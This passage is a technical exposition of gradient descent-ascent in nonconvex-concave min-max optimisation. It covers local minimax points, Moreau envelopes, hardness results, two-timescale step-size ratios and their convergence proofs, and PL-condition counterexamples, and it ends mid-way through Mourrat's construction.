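Both (−2, −2) and (1, 1) attract the GDA flow with equal speeds. The first is no surprise: any local Nash equilibrium with strict curvature on both sides attracts the flow. The second shows that the converse fails, which Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, proved with a quadratic function. Their function is convex in y. With the players' roles exchanged, so that the maximiser's side is concave, it is

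f(x, y) = −cx²/2 + bxy − ay²/2, with a > c > 0 and b² > ac.

The flow is dx/dt = cx − by, dy/dt = bx − ay. Its matrix has negative trace, c − a, and positive determinant, b² − ac, so every path converges to the origin. But with y fixed at 0, x = 0 is the minimiser's worst choice.

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, by Daskalakis and Panageas, gives an example of this type with c = ¼, a = 1 and b = 0.6. If the minimiser moves from 0 to 1 while y stays at 0, f falls from 0 to −0.125. But the maximiser's best response is then y = 0.6, which raises f to 0.055. In general Φ(x) = (b²/a − c)x²/2, so the origin is a strict minimum of Φ exactly when b² > ac.

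Whether this counts as a failure depends on the order of play. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry regard convergence to such points as undesirable because a player there would want to deviate. This objection is fair if the players move simultaneously. In robust training, however, the model is chosen first and the group weights are set in response, so the minimum of Φ is the right solution. The objection is stronger for their original function, where the maximiser ends up at the lowest point of its own payoff.

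Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, designed a method whose only attracting points are local Nash equilibria, assuming no stationary point is borderline. The method would have no attracting point on the example of Daskalakis and Panageas, although minimising Φ is easy there.

GDA with equal speeds can also miss a minimum of Φ. For f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², an example from Jin and colleagues, Φ(x) = 21x²/4. Here a and c are both 2, so the trace is zero and the flow circles the origin. Making the maximiser r times faster changes the trace to c − ra, and any r above 1 makes the flow converge to the origin. Jin and colleagues prove that as r goes to infinity, the attracting points of the flow become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which f has no curvature in some direction of y.

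### Local minimax points where f is flat in y

The degenerate cases matter here because f is often linear in y. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy, because f(0, y) is zero for every y, and if the minimiser moves to x, the reply y = x/2 brings f back to zero. But the trace of the flow's Jacobian is 2 for every ratio of speeds r, so plain GDA always moves away from the origin.

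*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a method that converges to such points. One difference from GDA is that an auxiliary variable v slowly follows y, and the maximiser's update includes a pull of strength s towards v. This has the same effect as subtracting (s/2)(y − v)² from the maximiser's payoff. In the example, the maximiser's best response becomes v + 2x/s, and the minimiser then faces −x² + 2xv + 2x²/s, which is convex in x if s is below 2.

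Second, after each gradient step the method picks a random point near y, and the maximiser moves there if f is higher by more than a set margin. This catches errors that derivatives at a single point can't reveal. For example, −x² + 2xy + y⁴ has the same gradient and second derivatives at the origin as −x² + 2xy, but y = 0 is now a minimum for the maximiser, and comparing f(0, 0) with f(0, 0.1) shows this. If f is concave in y, a zero gradient proves that y is a maximum, so the comparisons add nothing and the benefit comes from the pull.

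The theorems cover local minimax points that are calm and nondegenerate. A point is calm if the maximiser's reply has to move at most a fixed multiple of the distance the minimiser moved, and nondegenerate if the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible. The method converges to any such point if it starts close enough. If the game has a calm local minimax point and no degenerate stationary points, the method converges with probability one to some calm local minimax point from any nonstationary start. This partly answers Chae and colleagues' 2023 question of whether a first-order method can converge only to local minimax points. The theorems require both players to be unconstrained, so they don't apply when a player chooses group weights or probabilities.

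### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

If f is strongly concave in y, the slope of Φ is a good measure of progress. The best response moves at most κ times as far as x does, and Lin and colleagues show that Φ is smooth with constant 2κL.

Without strong concavity the best response can jump, and the slope of Φ jumps with it. In the earlier example f = xy with y between −1 and 1, both go from −1 to 1 as x passes zero, so Φ(x) = |x| has a kink there. Such kinks always point downwards, like a V. For each fixed y, adding (L/2)‖x‖² to f makes it convex in x, because the curvature of f in x is never below −L. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex too. This property of Φ, called weak convexity, rules out an upside-down V.

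At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides counts as a subgradient. For |x| at x = 0, the subgradients are all the numbers from −1 to 1. These include 0, so x = 0 is stationary. Everywhere else the slope is 1 or −1. If "ε-stationary" meant having a subgradient of length at most ε, then x = 0.000000001 would not be ε-stationary for any ε below 1, and an algorithm would have to reach x = 0 exactly.

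The Moreau envelope solves this problem by letting x borrow the value of a nearby point, at a price that grows with the distance:

Φ_λ(x) = min over w of [Φ(w) + ‖w − x‖²/(2λ)].

For Φ(x) = |x| and x > λ, the slope of the bracket in w is 1 + (w − x)/λ, so the best w is x − λ and the value is x − λ/2. If x is between −λ and λ, the best w is 0. Hence

Φ_λ(x) = x²/(2λ) if |x| ≤ λ, and |x| − λ/2 otherwise.

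The V now has a rounded bottom of width 2λ. The gradient there is x/λ, so for ε below 1, a point is ε-stationary for the envelope if it lies within λε of zero. (Subtracting λy²/2 from the maximiser's payoff produces the same function, since the maximum of xy − λy²/2 over y between −1 and 1 is Φ_λ(x).)

For a general nonconvex-concave game, Lin and colleagues use λ = 1/(2L). The bracket is then strongly convex and has a single minimiser x̂. The gradient of the envelope is 2L(x − x̂), and at x̂ the same vector is a subgradient of Φ, because the two terms in the bracket must balance. If this vector has length at most ε, then

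- x̂ is within ε/(2L) of x,
- Φ has a subgradient of length at most ε at x̂, and
- Φ(x̂) ≤ Φ(x).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the returned point x is within 0.005 of a point that is nearly stationary in the ordinary sense. The slope at x itself can still be large. For example, the function |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.005, although its minimum is at 0.

Joint stationarity of f is easier to check, since it needs no inner maximisation, but it gives less. If f is strongly concave in y and y is unconstrained, the slope of Φ at x can exceed the slope of f in x by up to κ times the slope in y. Without strong concavity the loss is worse. Consider

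f(x, y) = x²/2 + y(0.0001 + 0.01x), with y between 0 and 1.

At (0, 0) the slope in x is zero and the slope in y is 0.0001, so GDA barely moves. But the best response to x = 0 is y = 1, and the slope of Φ at x = 0 is 0.01, a hundred times the slope in y. The gradient of the envelope, with λ = ½, is about 0.0067. Lin and colleagues prove that joint stationarity to order ε² ensures that x is stationary for the envelope to order ε, so the loss of accuracy is never of a worse order than in this example.

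### What stationarity leaves open

A stationary point of Φ need not be a global minimum. In the quartic example above, gradient descent on Φ with small steps from any positive x converges to x = 1, where the loss is −0.42, but the global minimum is −2.67, at x = −2. No game algorithm removes this problem in general, because minimising any function g(x) is a nonconvex-concave game with f(x, y) = g(x), and finding even an approximate global minimum of a general smooth g is intractable.

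Stationarity of Φ is also a condition on x alone. With f = xy and y between −1 and 1, every y is a best response to x = 0, so (0, 1) is a global minimax point. But it is not jointly stationary, because the minimiser would gain by lowering x when y = 1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The final y in a run of GDA can also be a poor response to x.

If the user only needs the worst case for the returned x, they can hold x fixed and continue gradient ascent in y, which is a concave problem. In robust training this is trivial, because the worst case is the group with the highest loss. Finding a y that is part of an equilibrium is harder. For convex-concave games, Lin and colleagues suggest two separate runs, one with a fast maximiser to find x and one with a fast minimiser to find y. If f is nonconvex in x, the two runs solve different problems, so the x and y they find may not form an equilibrium.

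### Why concavity in y makes the problem tractable

Even these modest targets depend on concavity. When f(x, ·) is concave, gradient ascent can compute Φ(x), and a good enough inner solution gives a useful descent direction for x. The game then reduces to nonconvex minimisation, in which Φ or its envelope measures progress. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach an ε-stationary point is polynomial in 1/ε.

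If f is also nonconcave in y, local maxima can trap the inner ascent, so it cannot be relied on to compute Φ. The usual fallback is to seek a point that satisfies joint stationarity to accuracy ε. Such points always exist if f is smooth and each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. The requirement is weak, since local Nash and local minimax points satisfy it. Finding such a point is still hard, although proving this for the constraints that most games have took several years.

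In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that the problem is PPAD-hard under coupled constraints, where one player's allowed moves depend on the other's choice. PPAD is a class of search problems for which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution. It includes computing Nash equilibria of general two-player games, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for its hardest members. The proofs for coupled constraints use functions of the form f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y) and constrain x and y to be close, so that a stationary point gives a solution to a hard fixed-point problem about F.

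That function is linear in y, so concavity alone does not make a game tractable. The two players' constraints must also be independent (product constraints), as they are when x is a network's parameters and y is a set of group weights. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) show in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* that even bilinear games become PPAD-hard if each player has a different coupled constraint.

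Hardness took longer to prove for product constraints. Hardness proofs for ordinary Nash equilibria make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, overcame this by combining two hard problems. In their game, any stationary point either assigns consistent values to a circuit, which is PPAD-hard, or has x and y nearly equal in some block of variables, in which case it solves a hard fixed-point problem embedded in that block. Finding a stationary point is therefore PPAD-hard when every variable lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

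Two further papers by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) use the same constraints. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* shows that any algorithm that can query only the values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when ε shrinks only polynomially with the dimension. This bound requires no assumption about PPAD and holds even with unlimited computation between queries. It doesn't conflict with the convergence theorem of Hu and Simchi-Levi, which is for unconstrained games and guarantees only that the number of restarts is finite. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials that are linear in each individual variable. Such a polynomial can still be nonconcave in y as a whole, because a product such as y₁y₂ curves upwards along the line y₁ = y₂.

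All of these constructions need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) treats the smallest case, in which x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an ε-approximate fixed point of GDA, so going from ε = 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ multiplies the lower bound by 100. It also proves that the problem is hard for CLS, even when the algorithm can read the program that computes f. CLS is a class inside PPAD that contains the search for stationary points in ordinary minimisation.

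This is less hard than in high dimensions, since searching a fine grid of the square takes only about 1/ε² evaluations. Finding a stationary point of a function of one variable is much easier, since bisection on the sign of the slope takes only about log(1/ε) evaluations. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the interaction between the players.

Concavity in y removes this difficulty. For each x, bisection on y finds a best response, and the slope of f in x at that response is a slope of Φ. A second bisection, on x, then finds either a point where this slope is nearly zero or a kink where it changes sign. At a kink, the best responses from the two sides give slopes of opposite sign, so some y between them gives a slope of zero. Because f is concave in y, that y is also nearly a best response. The search takes on the order of log²(1/ε) evaluations.

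## Two-timescale updates: why a faster maximiser helps

Bisection is no use for a model with millions of parameters. GDA itself can find stationary points of Φ when f is concave in y, provided that the maximiser moves fast enough. The following game shows why speed matters:

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + xy − y²/4.

The best response to x is y = 2x, which gives Φ(x) = −x²/2 + 2x² − x² = x²/2. Gradient descent on Φ would take x straight to zero. But the minimiser in GDA uses the slope of f at the current y, which is y − x, so each descent step moves x away from y. If x is 1 and y is still 0, the minimiser keeps raising x until y overtakes it. The maximiser moves y towards 2x, so y can overtake x, but if the maximiser is slow, x will have moved far from zero by then.

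### A threshold of two

Let y move r times as fast as x, where r is again the ratio η_y/η_x. The GDA flow is

dx/dt = x − y, dy/dt = r(x − y/2),

so its matrix has rows (1, −1) and (r, −r/2). The determinant, −r/2 + r = r/2, is always positive, so the flow converges if and only if the trace, 1 − r/2, is negative, which means that r is above 2.

The eigenvalues solve λ² − (1 − r/2)λ + r/2 = 0. At two speeds they are

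r = 1: λ = ¼ ± (√7/4)i, or about 0.25 ± 0.66i

r = 4: λ = −½ ± (√7/2)i, or about −0.5 ± 1.32i.

At equal speeds (r = 1) the players spiral outwards, and their distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 11 with each turn. At r = 2 they stay on closed orbits, and at r = 4 they spiral inwards, with the distance shrinking by a factor of about 11 per turn. Once r is above about 11.7, the eigenvalues are real and the players no longer spiral. At r = 12, for example, the eigenvalues are −2 and −3. As r grows further, one eigenvalue approaches −1, the rate of gradient flow on Φ, and the other is close to −r/2, the rate at which y converges to its best response.

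Finite steps make the condition stricter for simultaneous GDA, which converges on this game for r between 2 and 11.7 if η_x is below 1 − 2/r. This limit on η_x is ½ at r = 4 and about 0.048 at r = 2.1. Alternating GDA converges only if r is above 2/(1 + η_x), which is nearly the same threshold when the steps are small.

### The general theorem

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gave the first proof of the general result, which dates from 2019. Lin and colleagues gave a simpler proof in 2025. The result covers simultaneous GDA with exact gradients, where x is unrestricted and the set Y is convex and bounded with diameter D. It requires f to be L-smooth and Φ to be bounded below.

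If f is also strongly concave in y, the step sizes are

η_x = 1/(16(κ + 1)²L), η_y = 1/L.

Let Δ be the amount by which Φ(x₀) exceeds the minimum of Φ, and let δ₀ be the squared distance between y₀ and the best response to x₀. Then, with constants rounded up, the average of ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² over T steps is at most

(40(κ + 1)²LΔ + 6κL²δ₀)/T.

With L = 1, κ = 10, Δ = 1 and a maximiser that starts at its best response, this guarantees a 0.1-stationary point within 484,000 steps.

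If f is only concave in y, the theorem also assumes that the slope of f in x never exceeds some constant R. Φ can then have kinks, so the goal is to find a point where the gradient of its Moreau envelope is small.

| | f strongly concave in y | f only concave in y |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser's step size η_y | 1/L | 1/L |
| Minimiser's step size η_x | order 1/(κ²L) | order ε⁴/(L³R²D²) |
| Step ratio r | order κ² | order ε⁻⁴ |
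| Gradient computations | order κ²ε⁻² | order ε⁻⁶ |

Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 thus multiplies the bound by 100 with strong concavity and by a million without it. (Noisy gradients raise the two costs to order κ³ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁸.)

An older way to use concavity is a nested loop, in which the maximiser nearly solves its problem before each step by the minimiser. Since Φ is smooth with constant 2κL, gradient descent on it needs order κε⁻² steps, and each of these needs about κ log(1/ε) steps of gradient ascent. The total is κ²ε⁻² times a logarithm, which is also what Lin and colleagues list for the nested method that Jin and colleagues analysed. Two-timescale GDA needs about the same total number of steps. Its minimiser takes about κ times as many steps as in the nested loop, each about κ times smaller, and the maximiser takes only one step for each of them.

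In experiments, the single loop did better than nested methods. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers against an opponent that perturbs the images, with a penalty on the perturbation intended to make the opponent's problem strongly concave. They compared GDA with a step-size ratio of 20 to a nested method with equal step sizes and 20 ascent steps per descent step. On all three datasets, GDA reached higher test accuracy in the same time. In the 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues also found GDA faster than a nested method on robust logistic regression with six datasets. There they chose the ratio by trying 10, 100 and 1,000 and keeping the best, rather than computing it from κ.

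### The proof with strong concavity

The squared tracking error is δₜ = ‖yₜ − b(xₜ)‖², where b(x) is the best response to x. Earlier analyses of nested methods required yₜ to be close to b(xₜ) at every step. GDA can't guarantee this, so the proof shows that the sum of the δₜ is small.

A small move in x can't move the best response far. If x moves a distance d, the slope of f in y changes by at most Ld. By strong concavity, this slope changes by at least μ per unit that y moves, so y needs to move at most Ld/μ = κd to bring the slope back to zero. The same bound holds when the best response lies on the boundary of Y. The slope of Φ at x equals the slope of f in x at y = b(x), so it changes by at most L(d + κd) ≤ 2κLd, which means Φ is smooth.

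Now consider one step of the maximiser. If x stood still, a projected ascent step of size 1/L would multiply the squared distance to the best response by at most 1 − 1/κ. But x moves during the same step, and this shifts the best response by up to κ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖. Adding the two distances and squaring produces a cross term, which the proof absorbs by giving up half of the contraction:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))δₜ + 2κ³‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖².

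The minimiser's move is η_x times the slope of f in x at yₜ, and that slope differs from ∇Φ(xₜ) by at most L√δₜ. Substituting this gives the tracking-error recursion:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³L²η_x²)δₜ + 4κ³η_x²‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖².

With the theorem's η_x, the bracket is at most 1 − 1/(4κ), so an old error decays over roughly 4κ steps. New error comes only from the gradient of Φ. This gradient goes to zero as x approaches a stationary point, so y approaches the maximiser for the current x.

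From the minimiser's side, each step is a gradient step on Φ with an error of at most L√δₜ in the gradient. Because Φ is smooth and η_x is small,

Φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(xₜ) − (7/16)η_x‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² + (9/16)η_xL²δₜ.

Φ can therefore rise for a while if y starts far from its best response. To bound the total, sum the recursion over the whole run:

sum of δₜ ≤ 4κδ₀ + 16κ⁴η_x² × (sum of ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖²).

We substitute this into the sum of the descent inequalities. The tracking errors then add at most (9/256)η_x times the sum of the squared gradients, plus a fixed amount due to the starting point. The descent term is (112/256)η_x times the same sum, which leaves (103/256)η_x times the sum as descent. Since Φ can fall by at most Δ, the sum of the squared gradients is bounded, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

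A rough calculation shows where the κ² comes from. Suppose x moves steadily by η_x‖∇Φ‖ per step. The best response then moves away by up to κη_x‖∇Φ‖ per step, while the maximiser, with η_y = 1/L, closes about 1/(2κ) of the distance. The two balance when y is about 2κ²η_x‖∇Φ‖ behind. This lag causes an error of up to about 2κ²Lη_x‖∇Φ‖ in the minimiser's gradient. That bound is smaller than the gradient itself only if η_x is below 1/(2κ²L), which means the ratio η_y/η_x must be above 2κ².

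### What changes without strong concavity

As μ goes to zero, κ goes to infinity and both halves of the tracking argument fail. A gradient ascent step no longer shrinks the distance from y to the best response by a fixed fraction, and the best response itself can jump. In the game f = xy with y between −1 and 1, the best response jumps from 1 to −1 when x drops below zero, so a maximiser at y = 1 is then at distance 2 from it.

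But the maximiser loses only 0.002 in payoff at x = −0.001, where the best payoff is 0.001 and y = 1 gives −0.001. The proof therefore tracks the gap in value, hₜ = Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ), rather than the distance. This gap changes slowly as x moves, because the slope of f in x is at most R and each step moves x by at most η_xR.

To bound the gaps, the proof uses a standard property of gradient ascent on concave functions. For any fixed point y in Y,

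f(xₜ, y) − f(xₜ, yₜ₊₁) ≤ (L/2)(‖y − yₜ‖² − ‖y − yₜ₊₁‖²).

Summed over many steps, the right-hand side cancels except at the two ends, and what remains is at most LD²/2. The cancellation requires the same y throughout, whereas the best response changes from step to step. Lin and colleagues therefore cut the run into blocks of B steps and compare the maximiser, throughout a block, with the best response to the x at the start of the block. This comparison point gets out of date, but k steps into the block that costs at most 2kη_xR². Altogether the average gap over the run is at most

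η_xR²(B + 1) + LD²/(2B) + h₀/T.

The first term grows with the block length B, while the second shrinks. The best choice of B is of order (D/R)√(L/η_x), which gives an average gap of order RD√(Lη_x).

The descent inequality now concerns the envelope Φ_λ with λ = 1/(2L):

Φ_λ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ_λ(xₜ) − (η_x/4)‖∇Φ_λ(xₜ)‖² + 2η_xLhₜ + η_x²LR².

To keep the gaps from cancelling the descent, L times the average gap must be of order ε² or less. The average gap shrinks only with the square root of η_x, so η_x must be of order ε⁴. The minimiser then needs on the order of 1/(η_xε²) steps, or ε⁻⁶.

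The boundedness of Y matters much more when f is merely concave in y than when it is strongly concave. In the strongly concave case, it serves mainly to bound the starting error δ₀ by D², and any finite starting distance would do as well. Without strong concavity, the maximiser may have to cross the whole of Y in every block, and D² enters the bound each time. If Y is unbounded, there may be no best response, as with f = xy when x ≠ 0. Lin and colleagues call boundedness an assumption of convenience, which is fair only for the strongly concave half of the theorem.

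Smoothness also affects the rates. Networks with the common ReLU activation have kinks, and a constant ascent step can keep jumping across them. The 2025 paper shows that GDA still converges on such functions if their slopes are bounded and the curvature in x is bounded below. With strong concavity, the maximiser's step size shrinks as 1/(μt) within each block and resets to 1/μ at the start of the next, and the complexity is of order ε⁻⁶ up to logarithms. With concavity alone, the complexity is of order ε⁻⁸.

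### Bilinear games still circle

The theorem doesn't apply to f = xy when y is unbounded, so the divergence of simultaneous GDA in that case doesn't contradict it. The theorem does apply when y is restricted to values between −1 and 1, but GDA still never converges.

Take η_y = 1 and η_x = 0.0001, and start at x = 0 and y = 1. The minimiser lowers x, the maximiser then lowers y, and y reaches −1 before x has returned to zero. The same then happens in the opposite direction, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, about once every 630 steps. But x never gets further than about 0.01 from zero. The gradient of the envelope at x is 2x here, so every x on the cycle is stationary to within about 0.02.

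In general, the swing in x is about 1/√r when the steps are small. At equal speeds it would be about 1, and the minimiser would spend most of its time far from the solution. A faster maximiser flattens the cycle in the x direction, the only direction the theorem covers, but does not remove it. The theorem's step size is also very conservative here. For ε = 0.02 it gives an η_x of about 10⁻¹¹, ten million times smaller than the step that was enough in this example.

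### How large the ratio has to be

In the opening game, the flow converges for any ratio above 2. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove more generally that a jointly stationary point with nondegenerate curvature attracts the flow for every r above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Jin and colleagues had described only the limit as r goes to infinity. One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples contains the opening game with the sign of y reversed. If f is strongly concave in y, a strict local minimax point is one where x is a minimum of Φ and Φ curves strictly upwards. Any other point that attracts the flow at some ratio stops doing so once r is large enough.

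Fiez and Ratliff also show how to compute the threshold for a given point from the second derivatives of f there. A user usually doesn't know the point in advance, so a bound in terms of κ is more useful. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, provide one. They study

f(x, y) = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²,

which is the opening game if L = 1 and μ = ½. The trace of its flow is L − rμ, so simultaneous GDA fails to converge for every r up to κ, whatever the step size. (They let L bound the three kinds of second derivative separately, which gives κ = 2 for the opening game.) Conversely, near any strict local minimax point, a ratio of 2κ always suffices, with η_y = 1/(4L). Any ratio above κ also works if the steps are small enough, so κ is the exact threshold in the worst case.

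That is far below the κ² of the global theorem. For the opening game, L in the joint sense is about 1.78 and κ is about 3.6, so the theorem's step sizes have a ratio of about 333, although any ratio above 2 would be enough.

The reason for the difference is visible if we write the opening game in terms of x and the tracking error e = y − 2x. The flow becomes

dx/dt = −x − e, de/dt = 2x − (r/2 − 2)e.

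The global proof uses only the size of the error, not its sign. By this kind of argument, e levels off at around 2x/(r/2 − 2) in these equations, and x is sure to shrink if e is smaller than x, which requires r above 8. For r between 2 and 8, the error can exceed the gradient of Φ, so x overshoots zero and comes back, but the oscillation still dies out. The same calculation for Li and colleagues' whole family of functions gives a threshold ratio of 2κ², although the true threshold is κ.

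A quadratic game has the same second derivatives everywhere, so an oscillation that dies out near the solution also dies out far away. In other games the curvature can change, so it is harder to rule out an error that always pushes x in a bad direction. Ha proves that this concern is justified for games that satisfy only the PL condition in y. For any fixed ratio below a constant times κ², there is a game on which GDA with exact gradients never gets near a stationary point, even though Φ is a convex quadratic.

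Ha's game is not concave in y. For strongly concave games, GDA can fail when the step-size ratio is below κ and always succeeds when it is of order κ², but the known results don't settle what happens in between. Li and colleagues left the best ratio for these games as an open problem in 2022, and in October 2026 Ha listed extending the lower bounds to concave games as future work.

### What a high ratio costs

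The theorem holds for any ratio η_y/η_x of order κ² or more, but the maximiser's step size η_y can't be increased indefinitely. On −Ly²/2, for example, gradient ascent diverges when η_y exceeds 2/L. Beyond that point, the only way to raise the ratio is to lower η_x, which slows the minimiser.

In the opening game, for example, with η_y fixed at ½, simultaneous GDA needs the following numbers of steps to get ten times closer to the solution in the long run.

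| Ratio r | η_x | Steps to get ten times closer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | diverges |
| 2 | 0.25 | diverges |
| 4 | 0.125 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 441 |
| 333 | 0.0015 | 1,514 |

The best ratio r is near 12, where the spiral disappears. Above it, y is already close to its best response almost all the time, so increasing r further only slows x down. At the ratio used in the global theorem, GDA takes about 70 times as many steps as at r = 10.

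Li and colleagues prove that this holds near any strict local minimax point. For ratios r of 2κ or more, GDA needs on the order of rκ_x log(1/ε) steps, where κ_x is L divided by the curvature of Φ in its flattest direction (or 1, if that curvature exceeds L). A matching lower bound shows that the factor r is unavoidable. At r = 2κ, the number of steps is of the same order as for gradient descent on Φ, where the minimiser knows the best response at every step. At r = κ², GDA needs κ/2 times as many steps as at r = 2κ, or 50 times as many for κ = 100.

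Far from a solution the cost also grows in proportion to r, and a simple function shows why. Suppose Φ is a long straight slope of steepness s, with smooth bends at the ends. Each step lowers Φ by η_xs², so after T steps the minimiser is still on the slope if η_xs²T is less than the total drop Δ. For any T we can therefore choose a slope with s² close to Δ/(η_xT) on which the gradient doesn't shrink at all during the run. With η_x = 1/(rL), this is rLΔ/T. Ha uses such a corridor to prove that, for ratios of order κ² and above, the guaranteed average of the squared gradient can't be better than order rLΔ/T. With r = κ² this matches the upper bound of Lin and colleagues. The corridor doesn't involve y, so subtracting μy²/2 turns it into a strongly concave game, and even there GDA can beat κ²ε⁻² only with a smaller ratio. (Other algorithms can do better. One adds a slowly moving centre for x,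 which reduces κ² to κ.)

Li and colleagues tested different step-size ratios on random quadratic games with four variables per player and κ = 100, keeping η_y at 1/(2L). With a ratio of 2κ², x hardly moved for about the first 1,000 steps, and f rose because only the maximiser was making progress. After that, f fell slowly as x descended on Φ. With a ratio of 2κ, both players improved together from the start and the run converged faster. A ratio well below 2κ was faster still on one game but diverged on another, so users can't safely reuse a ratio they tuned on a different problem.

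Evidence from neural networks is mixed. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another, the maximiser, learns to tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues trained GANs on two image datasets with step-size ratios of 1, 10 and 100, keeping the maximiser's step size at 0.001. Equal step sizes worked best, and higher ratios slowed training and worsened the final results. Fiez and Ratliff, who also trained GANs on two image datasets, found that a faster maximiser can improve performance and stability, but that the benefit depends on how strongly they regularised the maximiser. Neither result contradicts the theorems, because a GAN's loss is generally not concave in the maximiser's parameters.

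## How far concavity can be weakened before cycles return

The maximiser in a GAN is a neural network, so f is rarely concave in its parameters. The usual substitute for strong concavity is the PL condition, which allows f(x, ·) to have any shape as long as its slope is large wherever f is far below its maximum. This guarantees convergence if the maximiser is much faster than the minimiser, but not if they move at equal speeds, even when both players satisfy the condition.

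### Why a wide network can satisfy the PL condition

Let w be a network's parameters, h(w) the vector of its outputs on the training data, and ℓ a loss that is strongly convex in those outputs with constant μ, such as squared error. As a function of w, the loss is g(w) = ℓ(h(w)), which is usually not convex. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h, the chain rule gives ∇g = Jᵀ∇ℓ. Suppose that multiplying a vector by Jᵀ always leaves it at least σ times as long as before. Then

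½‖∇g‖² ≥ ½σ²‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ μσ²(ℓ − ℓ_min),

so g satisfies the PL condition with constant μσ². The number σ is the smallest singular value of J, and it can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as outputs. Networks with many more parameters than they need to fit their data are called overparameterised.

Strong convexity in w would be too strong an assumption for such a network. For example, if h(w) = w₁ + w₂ and ℓ(h) = h², then g is zero along the line w₁ = −w₂, so g is not strongly convex. But it satisfies the PL condition with constant 4.

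### What a faster maximiser preserves

If f satisfies the PL condition in y, every stationary point of f in y is a global maximum over y, so gradient ascent can still compute Φ. Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018), in *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, used this in a nested method that takes several ascent steps per descent step and finds an ε-stationary point in about ε⁻² iterations. Ha proves that single-loop simultaneous GDA also works with a step-size ratio of order κ², needing on the order of κ²ε⁻² steps with exact gradients, the same order as under strong concavity.

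If f satisfies the condition in x as well, GDA can find a saddle point. At any point where both gradients vanish, the two PL inequalities force f(x, y) to equal both its minimum over x and its maximum over y, so neither player can gain by any move, however large. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, prove that stationary points, saddle points and global minimax points therefore coincide, assuming that a saddle point exists. They then prove that alternating GDA converges to one from any start, with step sizes

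η_x = μ_y²/(18L³), η_y = 1/L.

Here μ_x and μ_y are the two players' PL constants. The ratio of the step sizes is 18(L/μ_y)², and each step multiplies a weighted sum of Φ(x) − min Φ and Φ(x) − f(x, y) by at most 1 − μ_xμ_y²/(36L³). Doan (2021) proves in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* that the continuous flow with separate speeds also converges exponentially under two-sided PL.

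The guarantee can be extremely weak. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is

f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y,

which is neither convex in x nor concave in y and has μ_x = 1/16 and μ_y = 1/11. With L = 28, the bound needs about 3.5 billion steps to fall by a factor of ten. In their experiments on this function, both simultaneous and alternating GDA converged at a linear rate. But they also observed that GDA with equal step sizes, even small ones, may fail to reach a saddle point in other games.

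### Mourrat's counterexample at equal speeds

In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, published in February 2026, Jean-Christophe Mourrat proved that the equal-speed flow can fail to converge even in two dimensions. The counterexample is a smooth function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the PL condition in both variables and whose only critical point is a saddle at the origin. Yet from every starting point in some open set, the equal-speed flow follows a closed path around the origin.

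The construction starts with the level lines of f, the curves along which f is constant. Let v = (v₁, v₂) point along them, so that v₁ ∂f/∂x + v₂ ∂f/∂y = 0. Now suppose that some other function E has a gradient proportional to (−v₁, v₂). Along the GDA flow,

dE/dt = −(∂E/∂x)(∂f/∂x) + (∂E/∂y)(∂f/∂y),

which is proportional to v₁ ∂f/∂x + v₂ ∂f/∂y and therefore zero. The players can never leave the curve of constant E on which they start. Away from the origin, Mourrat chooses the level lines so that

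E(x, y) = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴.

The curves of constant E are rounded squares around the origin, tilted by 22.5 degrees.

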